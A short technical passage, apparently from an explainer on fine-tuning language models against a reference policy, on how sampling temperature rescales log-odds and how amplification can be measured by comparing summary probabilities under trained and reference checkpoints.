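The sampling temperature also matters. At a temperature of 0.7, the log-odds between two possible next tokens are 1.43 times as large as at a temperature of 1. If the penalty compares probabilities at a temperature of 0.7, and training changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of e²⁰ at that temperature, the change is a factor of e¹⁴ when someone samples from the model at a temperature of 1.

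Huang and colleagues also released their model checkpoints, so anyone can measure amplification directly by computing a particular summary's probability under the trained model and dividing it by its probability under the reference policy. This works even for a summary that neither model would ever produce in practice. For a behaviour that many different summaries could show, measuring amplification still requires sampling from both models and counting how often the behaviour appears.
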